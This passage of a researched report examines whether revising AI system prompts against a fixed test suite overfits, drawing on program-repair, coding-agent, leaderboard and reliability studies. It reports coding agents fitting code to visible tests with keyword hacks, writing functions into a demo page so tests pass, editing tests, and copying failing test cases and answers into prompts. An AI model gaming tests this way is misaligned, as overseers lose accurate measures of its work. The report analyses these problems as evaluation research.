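With the original prompt, the model Qwen 2.5 passed 4 of the 30 extraction tests and 26 of the 30 document tests. With the general rules, it passed 22 extraction tests and 9 document tests. A team that tested only extraction would have seen a large improvement. The same rules raised the other model, Llama 3, from 19 document passes to 22. Commey also tried guidance that told the models to respect each task's format and sources. Qwen 2.5 then passed 25 extraction tests and 21 document tests, still five fewer document tests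 than with the original prompt.

This is evidence of side effects rather than overfitting, because Commey did not tune the rules on the extraction tests. Each test ran only once. Most checked formats, citation markers and expected words, so the results apply to safety mainly by analogy, but a safety instruction could similarly make the bank's assistant worse at explaining fees.

### Can a growing test suite rule out overfitting?

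*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) followed a marketing assistant through four weeks of development, with 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases. An automated gate compared each run with five thresholds, including at least 80% success overall and at least 95% on safety tests. Meanwhile, the main test suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios as the team added cases from internal use, past failures and new attacks.

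Maiorano argues that the results are inconsistent with overfitting because the success rate fell as the suite grew. If the team had been writing scenarios it knew the assistant would pass, the rate should have stayed level or risen. This is a reasonable argument that the suite was not too easy, but it does not rule out developer-side overfitting, in which the team fits the assistant to the tests. In that case, the success rate should fall when new scenarios are added and rise again as the team works on them, which is roughly what happened.

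| Change in the suite | Success in the last run before | Success in the first run after | Failures in the first run after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 to 86 scenarios | 100.0% | 94.2% | 5 |
| 86 to 88 scenarios | 98.8% | 95.5% | 4 |
| 88 to 106 scenarios | 100.0% | 93.4% | 7 |
| 106 to 133 scenarios | 99.1% | 95.5% | 6 |

The pass rate returned to 100% on the fifth run with 86 scenarios, the fourth with 88 and the seventh with 106. If all 59 original scenarios still passed when the suite first grew, five of the 27 new ones (19%) failed.

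Harder scenarios would cause the same drops in pass rate, and the team was deliberately adding hard ones. Chance also played a part. Four scenarios failed when the suite grew from 86 to 88, so if the team had only added scenarios, at least two of the failures were in old ones. Maiorano accepts that isolating the effect of harder tests would take controlled experiments on a fixed set. Running an early release and a late one on the same new scenarios would show whether the team's work had helped with anything beyond the tests it already had. The study shows directly that a product team's pass rate can fall on new tests and recover, but it doesn't show why.

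The safety results are even less informative. The safety score was 97% in every run with 59 or 86 scenarios, 98% with 88, 96% with 106 and 97% with 133. Within the main suite, the score changed only when the suite changed. It was always above the gate's 95% threshold, so the team could meet that threshold without fixing the remaining failures. The gate rejected two builds, both because too few of their answers cited sources.

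Answers could also pass the gate without being good. Maiorano had a judge model assess 40 passing test cases, and it rejected nine for problems such as invented features and truncated replies.

### A prompt change that passed weeks of tests

A better-documented failure occurred in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so staff added a line to the system prompt limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Staff tested the change internally for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations they ran, and Anthropic released it with the new model on 16 April.

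Users had been complaining since March that Claude Code had got worse. While investigating, Anthropic staff removed individual lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the prompt's length limit for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

The 3% drop is better evidence of the damage done by the prompt than the complaints are, because two earlier changes had also made the product worse. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other had a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. A drop on one evaluation out of several can happen by chance, but that is less likely here because the drop appeared with both models.

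The incident concerned coding quality, not safety, and it illustrates a gap in the evaluations more clearly than overfitting. Anthropic does not describe staff rewording the limit until the tests passed. The original evaluations may not have included the kind of work that the limit harmed. If so, held-out cases from the same evaluations would not have revealed the problem either.

Anthropic responded by promising to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also promised a trial period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable. A gradual release could also help the bank, because a prompt overfitted to its 200 tests would be used on real requests from only some customers at first.

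## What does software testing show about fixing until the tests pass?

Programmers were fixing code until its tests passed long before system prompts existed, and several studies have checked the resulting code against tests that were not used in the fixing. Nearly all of this evidence applies to prompts only by analogy, because the edits were to code.

### Homework programs that passed the teacher's tests

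The experiment closest to the bank's edit-test loop used students' homework. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from an introductory class at the University of California, Davis. Students could submit a program as often as they liked before the deadline. After each submission they learned how many of the instructor's six to nine tests it passed, but not which ones or what the tests contained. Their grade was proportional to the number of tests passed.

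Smith and colleagues made a second, held-out test suite for each program, mostly with a tool that generates inputs to exercise every branch of a correct solution. They then gave the faulty programs and the instructor's tests to two automated repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair. These tools delete lines of code or copy them from elsewhere in the program until it passes every test they were given.

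Each tool found a patch for nearly 60% of the programs that had failed at least one of the instructor's tests. By design, every patch passed all the tests the tool had used, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out ones. When a program already passed most of its tests, as the bank's assistant does, the tools were more likely to break a held-out test than to fix one.

The students' own finished programs also overfitted, often passing the instructor's tests but failing held-out ones. Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students and the tools. This is direct evidence that people who revise their work against a fixed set of tests can get a score that overstates the work's quality, even without seeing the tests. The bank's staff read every failing prompt, so they have more opportunity to write narrow fixes.

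The size of the effect is uncertain, though. The held-out tests differed in source and kind from the instructor's suite, so some failures may reflect inputs that suite did not cover. The comparison also covers only the students' finished programs, so it can't separate faults that their edits introduced from faults that were already there. The students were also beginners, writing programs of about 20 lines.

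GenProg produced a case patch for a student's program that was meant to return the median of three numbers. The program failed only when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. This time GenProg worked from the generated suite, where only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and the median in that test was the third number. GenProg's patch returned the third number in almost every case where the second was smaller than the first. The patched program passed all six tests, but it gave 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. It failed two of the instructor's seven tests, while the original had failed one. The student later rewrote the logic and found a general solution.

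The repair tools' patches passed more held-out tests when the visible suite was more complete. They also passed more when the instructor had written the suite from the requirements than when a tool had generated it from the code. GenProg normally trims a patch to the changes it needs to pass, but trimmed and untrimmed patches did equally well on held-out tests. A short case patch in a prompt may likewise be no more general than a long one. Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting in another family of repair tools, which derive patches by logical analysis of the program.

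### Coding agents that fit the visible tests

Language models now do much of this repair work. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) gave two models 449 reported problems from real Python projects. The tests that decide whether a problem is solved were hidden from the models, so a separate system used the same model to write a visible test from each problem report.

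Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempt passed the visible test for 229 problems, but 50 of those attempts (22%) failed the hidden tests. For the other 220 problems, the model used the test failure to revise its code up to 15 times. Another 22 solutions then passed the visible test, but 14 of them (64%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 33% of first-attempt passes and 59% of passes after revision failed the hidden tests. A pass after revision was therefore much weaker evidence that the code was correct than a pass at the first attempt.

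Revision was only one reason for the difference. The problems left over after the first attempt were probably harder, and the visible tests were sometimes poor. The model also changed the test in four of the 22 cases. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the text of the visible test and gave the model only the pass or fail result, the number of passes fell from 22 to 18, but 13 of the 18 still failed the hidden tests.

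Both models are old, but newer agents have the same problem. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents added features to a program in stages and wrote their own tests. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, its code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, but only 24.5% of the time if it had failed the previous stage. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, the agents' own tests barely predicted the hidden results, since the code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's own tests passed and 47.9% of the time when they failed.

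Some of those failures are unrelated to overfitting. In 18% of the failed stages, the hidden tests could not run, often because the agent's code lacked a function or used a different data type from the one the tests required. An agent that writes poor tests can also pass them without fitting its code to them.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the bank's situation, because the underlying model stayed fixed. In one part of the benchmark, five coding agents each tried to improve five existing AI agents by changing their prompts and the code around the model. Each task had an average of 22 visible cases and 49 held-out ones, drawn from the same pool. The revised versions scored 13.1 points higher than the originals on the visible cases but only 1.8 higher on the held-out ones.

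Luck explains some of this gap, since the procedure kept whichever version had the highest visible score. But Wang and colleagues also found changes fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. On PinchBench, a benchmark of office-style tasks, for example, two of the coding agents added code that looked for keywords in a task and then followed instructions written for one of the visible categories. One of them raised the visible score by 59.4 points and lowered the held-out score by 15.1. A rule that the bank's assistant applies only when a customer mentions the technology fund works in much the same way. None of these tasks was a safety test, and coding agents rather than human developers made the changes.

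Some coding assistants, when asked to add new examples to a prompt that was failing its tests, have also copied in the failing cases with their correct answers. The pass rate then rises whether or not the prompt has improved. The same could happen with the answer key that an optimizer wrote in Lumer and colleagues' experiment. A developer who delegates prompt edits can catch this copying by comparing the new examples with the test suite.

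Held-out tests don't reveal every way to pass a test suite without doing the job. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a data table as a library, code that other programs can reuse. The 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. Six agents working without the tests built real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 of the tests.

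In another 12 runs, the agent could run the tests and see the names of those that failed. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests. In the other, the agent never ran the suite, and its code passed 161. But in seven of the 12 runs, the agent had written at least one of four main functions, such as sorting, directly into the demonstration page. When Ma and colleagues disabled the library's column-resizing code in one of these seven runs, all 29 resizing tests still passed.

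In that case more tests of the same kind would have passed too, because the page did behave correctly. The suite measured the wrong thing, and the bank could make the same mistake if its policy requires the assistant to offer an appointment with an adviser but its tests check only that the assistant gives no advice.

### Looking for faults and estimating reliability

Software engineers distinguish two purposes of testing that are confused in the bank's pass rate. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call them debug testing and operational testing. In debug testing, people choose inputs they think are likely to make the program fail, so that developers can fix the faults. In operational testing, they draw inputs at random, with the same frequencies as in real use, to find out how reliable the program is. The bank's staff are doing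 debug testing when they invent prompts to draw out investment advice.

Frankl and colleagues compare the two with a simple model. A failure region is a set of failing inputs that a single fix would remove, much like the types of failure at Banks A and B. Let q be the chance that a real request falls in the region, and d the chance that a test written by staff does. If any of T tests hits the region, developers fix it completely. Otherwise it stays. The average failure rate afterwards is

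- q(1 − d)ᵀ with debug testing;
- q(1 − q)ᵀ with operational testing.

Debug testing therefore gives a safer product whenever d is larger than q. Suppose that one customer in 1,000 makes a kind of request that always gets forbidden advice (q = 0.1%), and that 2% of the staff's tests are of this kind (d = 2%). With 200 tests, debug testing lowers the average failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.002%, while operational testing lowers it only to 0.08%.

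The same choice of inputs makes the suite useless for estimating reliability. Staff would see about four failures in 200 tests, a failure rate of 2%, when the rate for customers is 0.1%. After the fix, staff would see no failures.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose 2% of customers ask for advice in a way that staff seldom think of, so that only one test in 1,000 resembles it. Suppose also that 5% of the tests use a trick that only one customer in 10,000 tries. In a suite of 200 tests, staff would find about ten failures caused by the trick, and fixing them would lower the true failure rate from 2.01% to 2%. There is an 82% chance that none of the 200 tests would include the common kind of request, in which case the suite would pass with that problem unfixed.

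A team can't avoid debug testing for very rare failures. Frankl and colleagues point out that debug testing might make a program extremely reliable, but that proving this would take an impractical number of random tests. Their model also counts all failures equally. A bank may reasonably spend more effort on a rare failure that could cost a customer their savings than on a common one that costs nothing, but it can still apply the model to each level of severity separately.

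They also describe how the way a test input is chosen can lead to a narrow fix. Testers often divide possible inputs into groups and take some tests from each. A developer who knows which group a failing test came from may find the problem faster, but may then fix only the part of the failure region inside that group. If the bank files a failed prompt under "customers close to retirement", that heading may lead the developer to write a case patch.

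### The pesticide paradox

A test suite becomes less useful for finding faults as developers fix what it finds. In *Software Testing Techniques*, Beizer (1990) called this the pesticide paradox. He argued that every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves behind subtler ones that it can't deal with, just as a pesticide kills the insects vulnerable to it and leaves the rest. Beizer adds that the software doesn't simply keep getting better, because it also grows more complex.

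The paradox would hold even without overfitting. If every rule the bank added worked for all customers, the 200 prompts would all pass and so be nearly useless for finding the next failure. With case patches the team is worse off, because the tests all pass while the old faults remain in other wordings. In one way, the comparison with insects fits chatbots better than ordinary software, because people who attack a chatbot adapt to the tests, unlike bugs in code.

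### How much more testing does a failure require?

Suppose the bank does operational testing properly, drawing new requests at random from those customers make. One fails, and the team edits the prompt. If the team then starts a fresh test of the same length, it ignores the evidence from the failure. A team that restarts often enough will eventually pass by luck, even if none of its edits worked.

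Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, deal with this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The requirement in their example is 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies. They treat all failure rates as equally likely before testing. After n tests with r failures, the probability density of the failure rate p is proportional to

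pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

If n tests produce no failures, the probability that the failure rate p is below a limit L is 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ⁺¹. For L = 0.001, this probability reaches 99% after 4,602 tests.

Suppose the 1,000th test fails and the developers fix the fault. The failure still counts, so the formula requires 6,635 tests in total, and the software must pass another 5,635 in a row. Starting again from zero would have required only 4,602. If the first test had failed, the software would have needed to pass 6,634 more.

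By the same formula, the bank needs the totals in the last column to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%.

| Failures so far | Total tests for the reactor | Total tests for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 298 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 472 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 627 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 772 |

If the bank's 100th random request fails, the assistant must handle 372 more without a failure. If the 250th fails, the rule requires only 222 more, fewer than the original 298. Littlewood and Wright consider this a weakness. They prefer the stricter rule behind the earlier example of 4,602 and 9,229 tasks. That rule sets a target for the chance of future failure-free operation and always requires a longer run after a failure.

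Neither rule accounts for a fix that makes the software worse. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that fear of such a fix was the original argument for treating repaired software as new and restarting the tests. A cautious bank could combine the two ideas and require both the total in the table and at least 298 clean requests since the last edit. After a failure at the 250th request, it would run 298 more tests instead of 222. The requests have to be new each time.

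### In defence of rerunning the same tests

Good software teams nevertheless rerun their regression suites after every change. In test-driven development, programmers first write a test for a new feature, then write code until the test passes. It seems reasonable for the bank's team to do the same.

Visible tests help people and machines build what was asked for. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, coding agents had to build a translator for scientific papers from a written description. All three attempts scored zero on held-out cases when the agents had no example cases, and the average rose to 34 out of 100 when they had two. Two more examples made no difference to the translator's score, and in a similar task they lowered the average from 33.5 to 15.2, though there were only three attempts per condition.

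Ahmed and colleagues also tried something close to test-driven development by showing the models the real tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed them for 223 problems, and 13 of those solutions (6%) broke features that had worked before. The figure for GPT-4o was 11%. These low rates don't show that the code generalized, because the only other tests in the experiment covered older features. A solution that fitted the visible tests too closely could have gone unnoticed.

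A regression suite can show that known faults have not returned. Littlewood and Wright rely on one to catch a fix that didn't work, and the bank should keep its 200 prompts for the same reason.

Case patches weaken a regression suite even for its proper purpose of detecting old faults that return. Suppose the bank's prompt contains both the broad rule against recommending investments and the patch about the technology fund. A year later, someone deletes the broad rule because it causes over-blocking. The assistant starts recommending other funds again, but the test about the technology fund still passes because of the patch. Developers could avoid this by deleting case patches once a broad rule is in place, provided the test still passes without them.

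### Is editing a prompt like fixing code?

A fix in code is often local. In a typical program, a changed condition affects only the inputs that reach that line, and a programmer can work out which inputs those are. In a larger program, tools can list every place that uses a function, so a team can often tell which tests a change might affect and run those first.

A new line in a system prompt becomes part of the input for every conversation, and nobody can trace its effects in this way. Commey's general rules and Anthropic's length limit both had side effects that only further tests revealed. Frankl and colleagues assume in their model that a fix never creates new failures and that a program always gives the same result for the same input. GenProg's patches show that programmers can't rely on the first assumption either, but for a language model both are doubtful. Evidence from code may therefore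 understate the side effects of prompt edits.

The comparison is less clear for fixes that are too narrow. GenProg could only delete and copy lines of code, and it had no description of what the program was for. The bank's staff can state the whole policy in one sentence, and the model may apply it to requests that nobody has listed, so prompt edits could generalize better than automated code repairs. But a correct code fix works every time an input reaches it, while a model may follow an instruction in one conversation and not in the next.

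Guardrails can be closer to ordinary software. If the bank adds a filter that blocks messages containing certain words, staff can run it over last month's messages and list the ones it would have stopped. The effect of rewording a judge model's instructions is harder to predict, because those instructions are also a prompt. After editing any prompt, the team has to rerun the whole suite, including the harmless requests, because it can't reliably tell which tests the edit couldn't have affected.

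## What do machine learning leaderboards show about reusing a test set?

A leaderboard publicly ranks systems by their scores on the same test. Entrants may submit thousands of versions, revising each based on earlier scores, so old leaderboards show what heavy reuse does to a test set. The most thorough studies of them found far less harm than the worst-case formulas allow. This evidence applies to safety suites only by analogy, because most entrants were training models to label data, not editing prompts.

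### Kaggle's hidden second score

The website Kaggle hosts machine learning contests. A typical contest provides labeled training examples and an unlabeled test set. Kaggle randomly divides the test set into a public and a private part and doesn't tell contestants which examples are in which. Contestants submit predictions for the whole test set, but during the contest they see only their score on the public part. Kaggle reveals the private scores at the end, and these decide the winners.

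*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) used this split to look for overfitting in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. A random split makes the two parts equally hard on average, and contestants got no feedback from the private part. The public score minus the private score therefore estimates how much a submission overfitted, though chance also affects the difference.

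For each of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues averaged the gap between public and private accuracy over all submissions. The average was within about two percentage points of zero in all but five contests, and it was negative about as often as positive, as expected by chance. The contests with other scoring rules had similar results, although their data did not allow the same statistical checks.

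An average over all submissions could hide overfitting among the leaders, who have usually adapted most to the public score, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of submissions. The leaders' public scores were about one point too high in an insurance contest with 24,532 submissions, and too low by about as much in a speech recognition contest of similar size.

In their strictest check, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the gaps were larger than a random split would produce. They often were, especially among the top submissions and less so among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern overfitting would produce. But some test sets were very large, one with more than a million examples, and at that size even a tiny gap is larger than chance would explain. They concluded that some contests had mild overfitting, but not enough to change which submissions ranked near the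 top.

The five exceptions are more relevant to the bank. In one, the split was not properly random. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from only seven people. The other three had very small test sets, with 90 public examples in one and 100 and 209 private examples in the others. The bank has 200 examples, while Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting, though they say that a reliable recommendation would need broader research.

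People can also overfit a leaderboard on purpose. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants. One team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public ranking but finished eighth in the final ranking. Its performance curve had a sharp peak on the public data that was missing on the private data. Eighth place was still a strong result, so all but the last small part of the team's advantage had generalized.

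*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that contestants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. However, some of its examples are the contests with the largest gaps, so they do not show how common the problem is.

### Rebuilding two well-used test sets

Researchers had been tuning models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for both (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, collecting 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

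The drop could have several causes. Let S be a model's error rate on the old test images and D its error rate on all the images that the old procedure might have produced. S′ and D′ are the same quantities for the new procedure. Then

S′ − S = (D − S) + (D′ − D) + (S′ − D′).

The term D − S is the effect of adapting to the old test set. D′ − D is the effect of the new procedure producing harder or easier images. S′ − D′ is the effect of chance in drawing the new images, and with 10,000 images it is unlikely to exceed one point.

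Recht and colleagues could not tell from a single model whether accuracy dropped because of adaptation to the old test set or because the new images were harder, so they compared older models with newer ones. Developers of newer models had more time to adapt to the old test set. If adaptation had caused the drop, the newer models' gains over the older ones should have been smaller on the new images than on the old ones. The bank's comparison of its first and final prompts relies on the same reasoning.

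| Model | Accuracy on the old test set | Accuracy on the new test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: a method that predates modern networks | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10: the top model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| *Improvement* | *12.8 points* | *22.4 points* |
| ImageNet: AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet: the top model on the old test set | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| *Improvement* | *26.4 points* | *28.2 points* |

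Across all the models, each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test images corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new images as on the old ones.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To test this, they built three ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidate images. Paid workers had picked out the images that showed a given object, such as a particular breed of dog, and the three sets differed in how often workers had picked each image. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with the least-picked images, 3.2 points lower on the middle set and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most-picked images. Choosing different correctly labelled images could therefore change accuracy by about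 14 points.

This shows that harder images could explain the whole drop, but not that they did. The set with the 11.8-point drop was the one Recht and colleagues designed to match the original. They also acknowledge that reuse might have inflated every model's score by a similar amount, which a comparison between models would not reveal. The Kaggle study does not have this weakness, because a random split gives two test sets of equal difficulty.

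The two studies changed some experts' minds. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the finding deeply surprising and accepts that overfitting was not the main problem with benchmarks. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable. They suspect that differences between the test data and later data harm reliability more than reuse does.

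### Why did so much reuse do so little harm?

Luck has little effect on scores when the test set is large. In the earlier example, 50 independent prompt versions all had a true failure rate of 5%, but the best measured rate was about 2% on 200 tests. On 10,000 tests, it would be about 4.5%. The bank's small suite therefore lacks most of this protection against luck.

Some leaderboards have also used small test sets. By 2024, entrants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning benchmarks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organizers acknowledged that this created a real risk of overfitting, even though entrants never saw the tasks.

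Similarity between models also helps protect a test set. Mania and colleagues studied 66 ImageNet models, which all classified the same 27.8% of test images correctly and the same 4.7% incorrectly, so those images can't make one model look better than another. Designs from an automated search on CIFAR-10 were even more alike, with two randomly chosen designs both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images. Mania and colleagues proved that enough similarity can also protect a test set when developers choose each version based on earlier scores. In one favourable case, the number of versions they can safely test is squared.

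The similarity between the bank's prompt versions reduces the error from picking a lucky wording, but not the error from case patches. Bank A's failures were of 500 rare types, and it patched the ten it had seen. Its first and final prompts would get the same verdict on 99.9% of new requests, yet they get different verdicts on all ten of the visible tests that had failed. The proof by Mania and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes that developers learn nothing about the test set except their scores.

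Kaggle's contestants did not see which test examples they had got wrong. ImageNet researchers had more information, because the correct labels for their test images were public. But the top model in the table still got about 8,500 of the 50,000 images wrong, far too many to fix one by one. Researchers also trained their models on a separate set of images and used the test images mainly to compare the results.

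Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may themselves limit the feedback they get from a test set, by paying attention to a new score only when it beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) proposes a similar restriction as a rule for leaderboards, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that entrants can still overfit severely when the test set is small.

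An engineer who reads every failure has no such limit. In a Kaggle contest, the examples that contestants can study in full are the training data, and nobody treats a high score on those as evidence that a model will do well on new data. The bank's team writes its rules from the 200 prompts, so those prompts also serve as training data. The bank can therefore learn little about its visible pass rate from the Kaggle results. They are more relevant to a held-out set for which the team sees only a score.

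### Publishing the best of many private attempts

Chatbot Arena is an influential leaderboard for language models. Visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, so there is no fixed test set to memorize. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues could not see these versions' scores, so could not measure how much either company gained.

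"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated the effect by entering models in Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of one model, submitted under different names, scored 1052 and 1069. The 17-point difference was due to chance, yet four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, but some of that difference may reflect a real difference in quality.

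Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. If this is the usual 95% margin, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average. Simulations by Singh and colleagues produced larger gains, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The main text reports about 50 points from testing 20 versions, while a summary box reports about 100 points from only ten.

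Part of the gain from private testing can be genuine. The simulated versions differed in real ability, and a company that releases the best of several versions gives its users a better model. A live leaderboard also keeps collecting votes after a release, which should gradually dilute any luck in the early score. The score misleads only to the extent that the winning version was lucky, and outsiders can't judge that without knowing how many versions the company tried.

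Singh and colleagues also trained models with different shares of Arena data. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. The gain came from training and carried over to new prompts of the same kind, so it is not strictly developer-side overfitting. It would still mislead anyone who took the score as a measure of general quality.

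Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this. They began investigating after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than rival models. After they raised the matter, the Arena's organizers published a policy in December 2024 in which they promised to sample models consistently. Singh and colleagues say the disparities continued. They want the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time per company.

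The bank could follow the first of these rules by recording every prompt version it tests and every result. A manager who hears only that the final version passed can't tell whether it was the second attempt or the fiftieth.

### Do agent scaffolds tuned to public tasks work on hidden ones?

A scaffold, or harness, consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model. Developers can change it without changing the model's weights, so tuning a scaffold to a public benchmark resembles editing a system prompt more than training an image classifier does.

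ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small visual games that come with no instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and they score higher for using fewer moves. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 are hidden. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the organizers hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games. The organizers then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen.

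On a variant of a game called TR87, one scaffold raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the scaffold. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked from, so the results show that a scaffold can help greatly on one new task and not at all on another. The foundation concluded that performance on games the builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones, but measuring the gap between seen and unseen games would also require scores on the original three.

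In a more extreme demonstration of overfitting, the foundation released a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves people had made. Its official leaderboard never includes scores on the public games, because developers can overfit to those games and because they are easier.

The foundation deliberately made the hidden games harder and different in kind, so comparing public scores with hidden ones would not settle how far builders overfit. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, quotes scores for GPT-5.6 Sol without their scaffold of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on a hidden set. With the scaffold, the same model scored 95.4% on the public games. If its hidden score with the scaffold turned out to be lower, some of the gap would have existed without the scaffold. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World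 Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) rightly concludes that its own near-perfect results show saturation of the public set only.

A scaffold that nobody has fitted to particular games can greatly raise a model's score on hidden ones. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on hidden games with a minimal scaffold that let it keep notes, and 98.6% at the same reasoning setting with a scaffold that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. A large improvement from changing only the text and code around a model is therefore not in itself a sign of overfitting.

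Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, did use held-out tasks of the same kind, although a program rather than a person revised the scaffold. They split Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, into 45 tasks for revising the scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The average success rate across three models on the final test was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

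Wang, Zhu and colleagues call this severe overfitting, but their other results are less clear. When they used all 89 tasks for both revision and testing, the single-attempt success rate rose only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%. The success rate reached 79.0% when they counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, but extra attempts help even if the scaffold stays the same. The revisions may simply have had little effect on any tasks. In AgentSWE, most of the improvement on visible cases disappeared on held-out ones, which is stronger evidence that scaffolds can overfit.

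### How far do these results apply to a safety suite?

The leaderboard studies are most reassuring about reusing a test set to choose between versions. If the bank wants to know which of two prompts is safer, a held-out set may stay useful for many comparisons, provided the team sees only the scores and the set is large enough to distinguish the prompts.

Leaderboards are less reassuring about the failure rate itself. The top CIFAR-10 model kept its first place on the new images, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. With the same increase, a bank that had promised to give forbidden advice in fewer than 2% of cases would have broken that promise without any overfitting, because the new cases were a little harder. A gap of two percentage points is small in the insurance contest, where the leaders were right 55% of the time. For an assistant with an observed failure rate of 1%, the same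 gap would mean a true rate of 3%.

Incentives also differ. A Kaggle contestant who overfits the public score risks losing the prize, because the private score decides the winner. If the bank releases its assistant as soon as the visible tests pass, the team has no comparable reason to avoid writing another case patch. The team would have such a reason if a held-out score decided whether the prompt could go live.

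## How can a held-out test set be used many times and stay valid?

A held-out test is easiest to interpret when a team runs it only once. The bank's team can edit its prompt against the development set for as long as it likes. It then freezes the prompt, the model version and the grader, and runs the held-out cases once. Those cases had no influence on the prompt, so their failure rate is a fair estimate. To reuse the cases, a team has to restrict what it learns from each test, and it usually needs more cases.

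### How many cases does one test need?

The bank needs to test its assistant on 299 fresh requests for investment advice, without a failure, to show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of such requests. This number comes from the calculation behind the rule of three.

Requiring zero failures also rejects some good prompts. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail at least one of the 299 cases about a quarter of the time. The team can allow a failure or two if it decides this before the test and uses more cases.

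| Failures allowed | Cases needed for one prompt | Chance that a prompt with a true rate of 0.1% passes | Cases needed for each of 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 597 |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 818 |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 1,009 |

The last column is for a team that runs 20 candidate prompts on the held-out set and keeps one that passes. Each bad candidate makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of error among the candidates, so each gets 0.25% instead of 5%. A prompt must then pass 597 cases without a failure. The team can use the same 597 cases for all 20 prompts.

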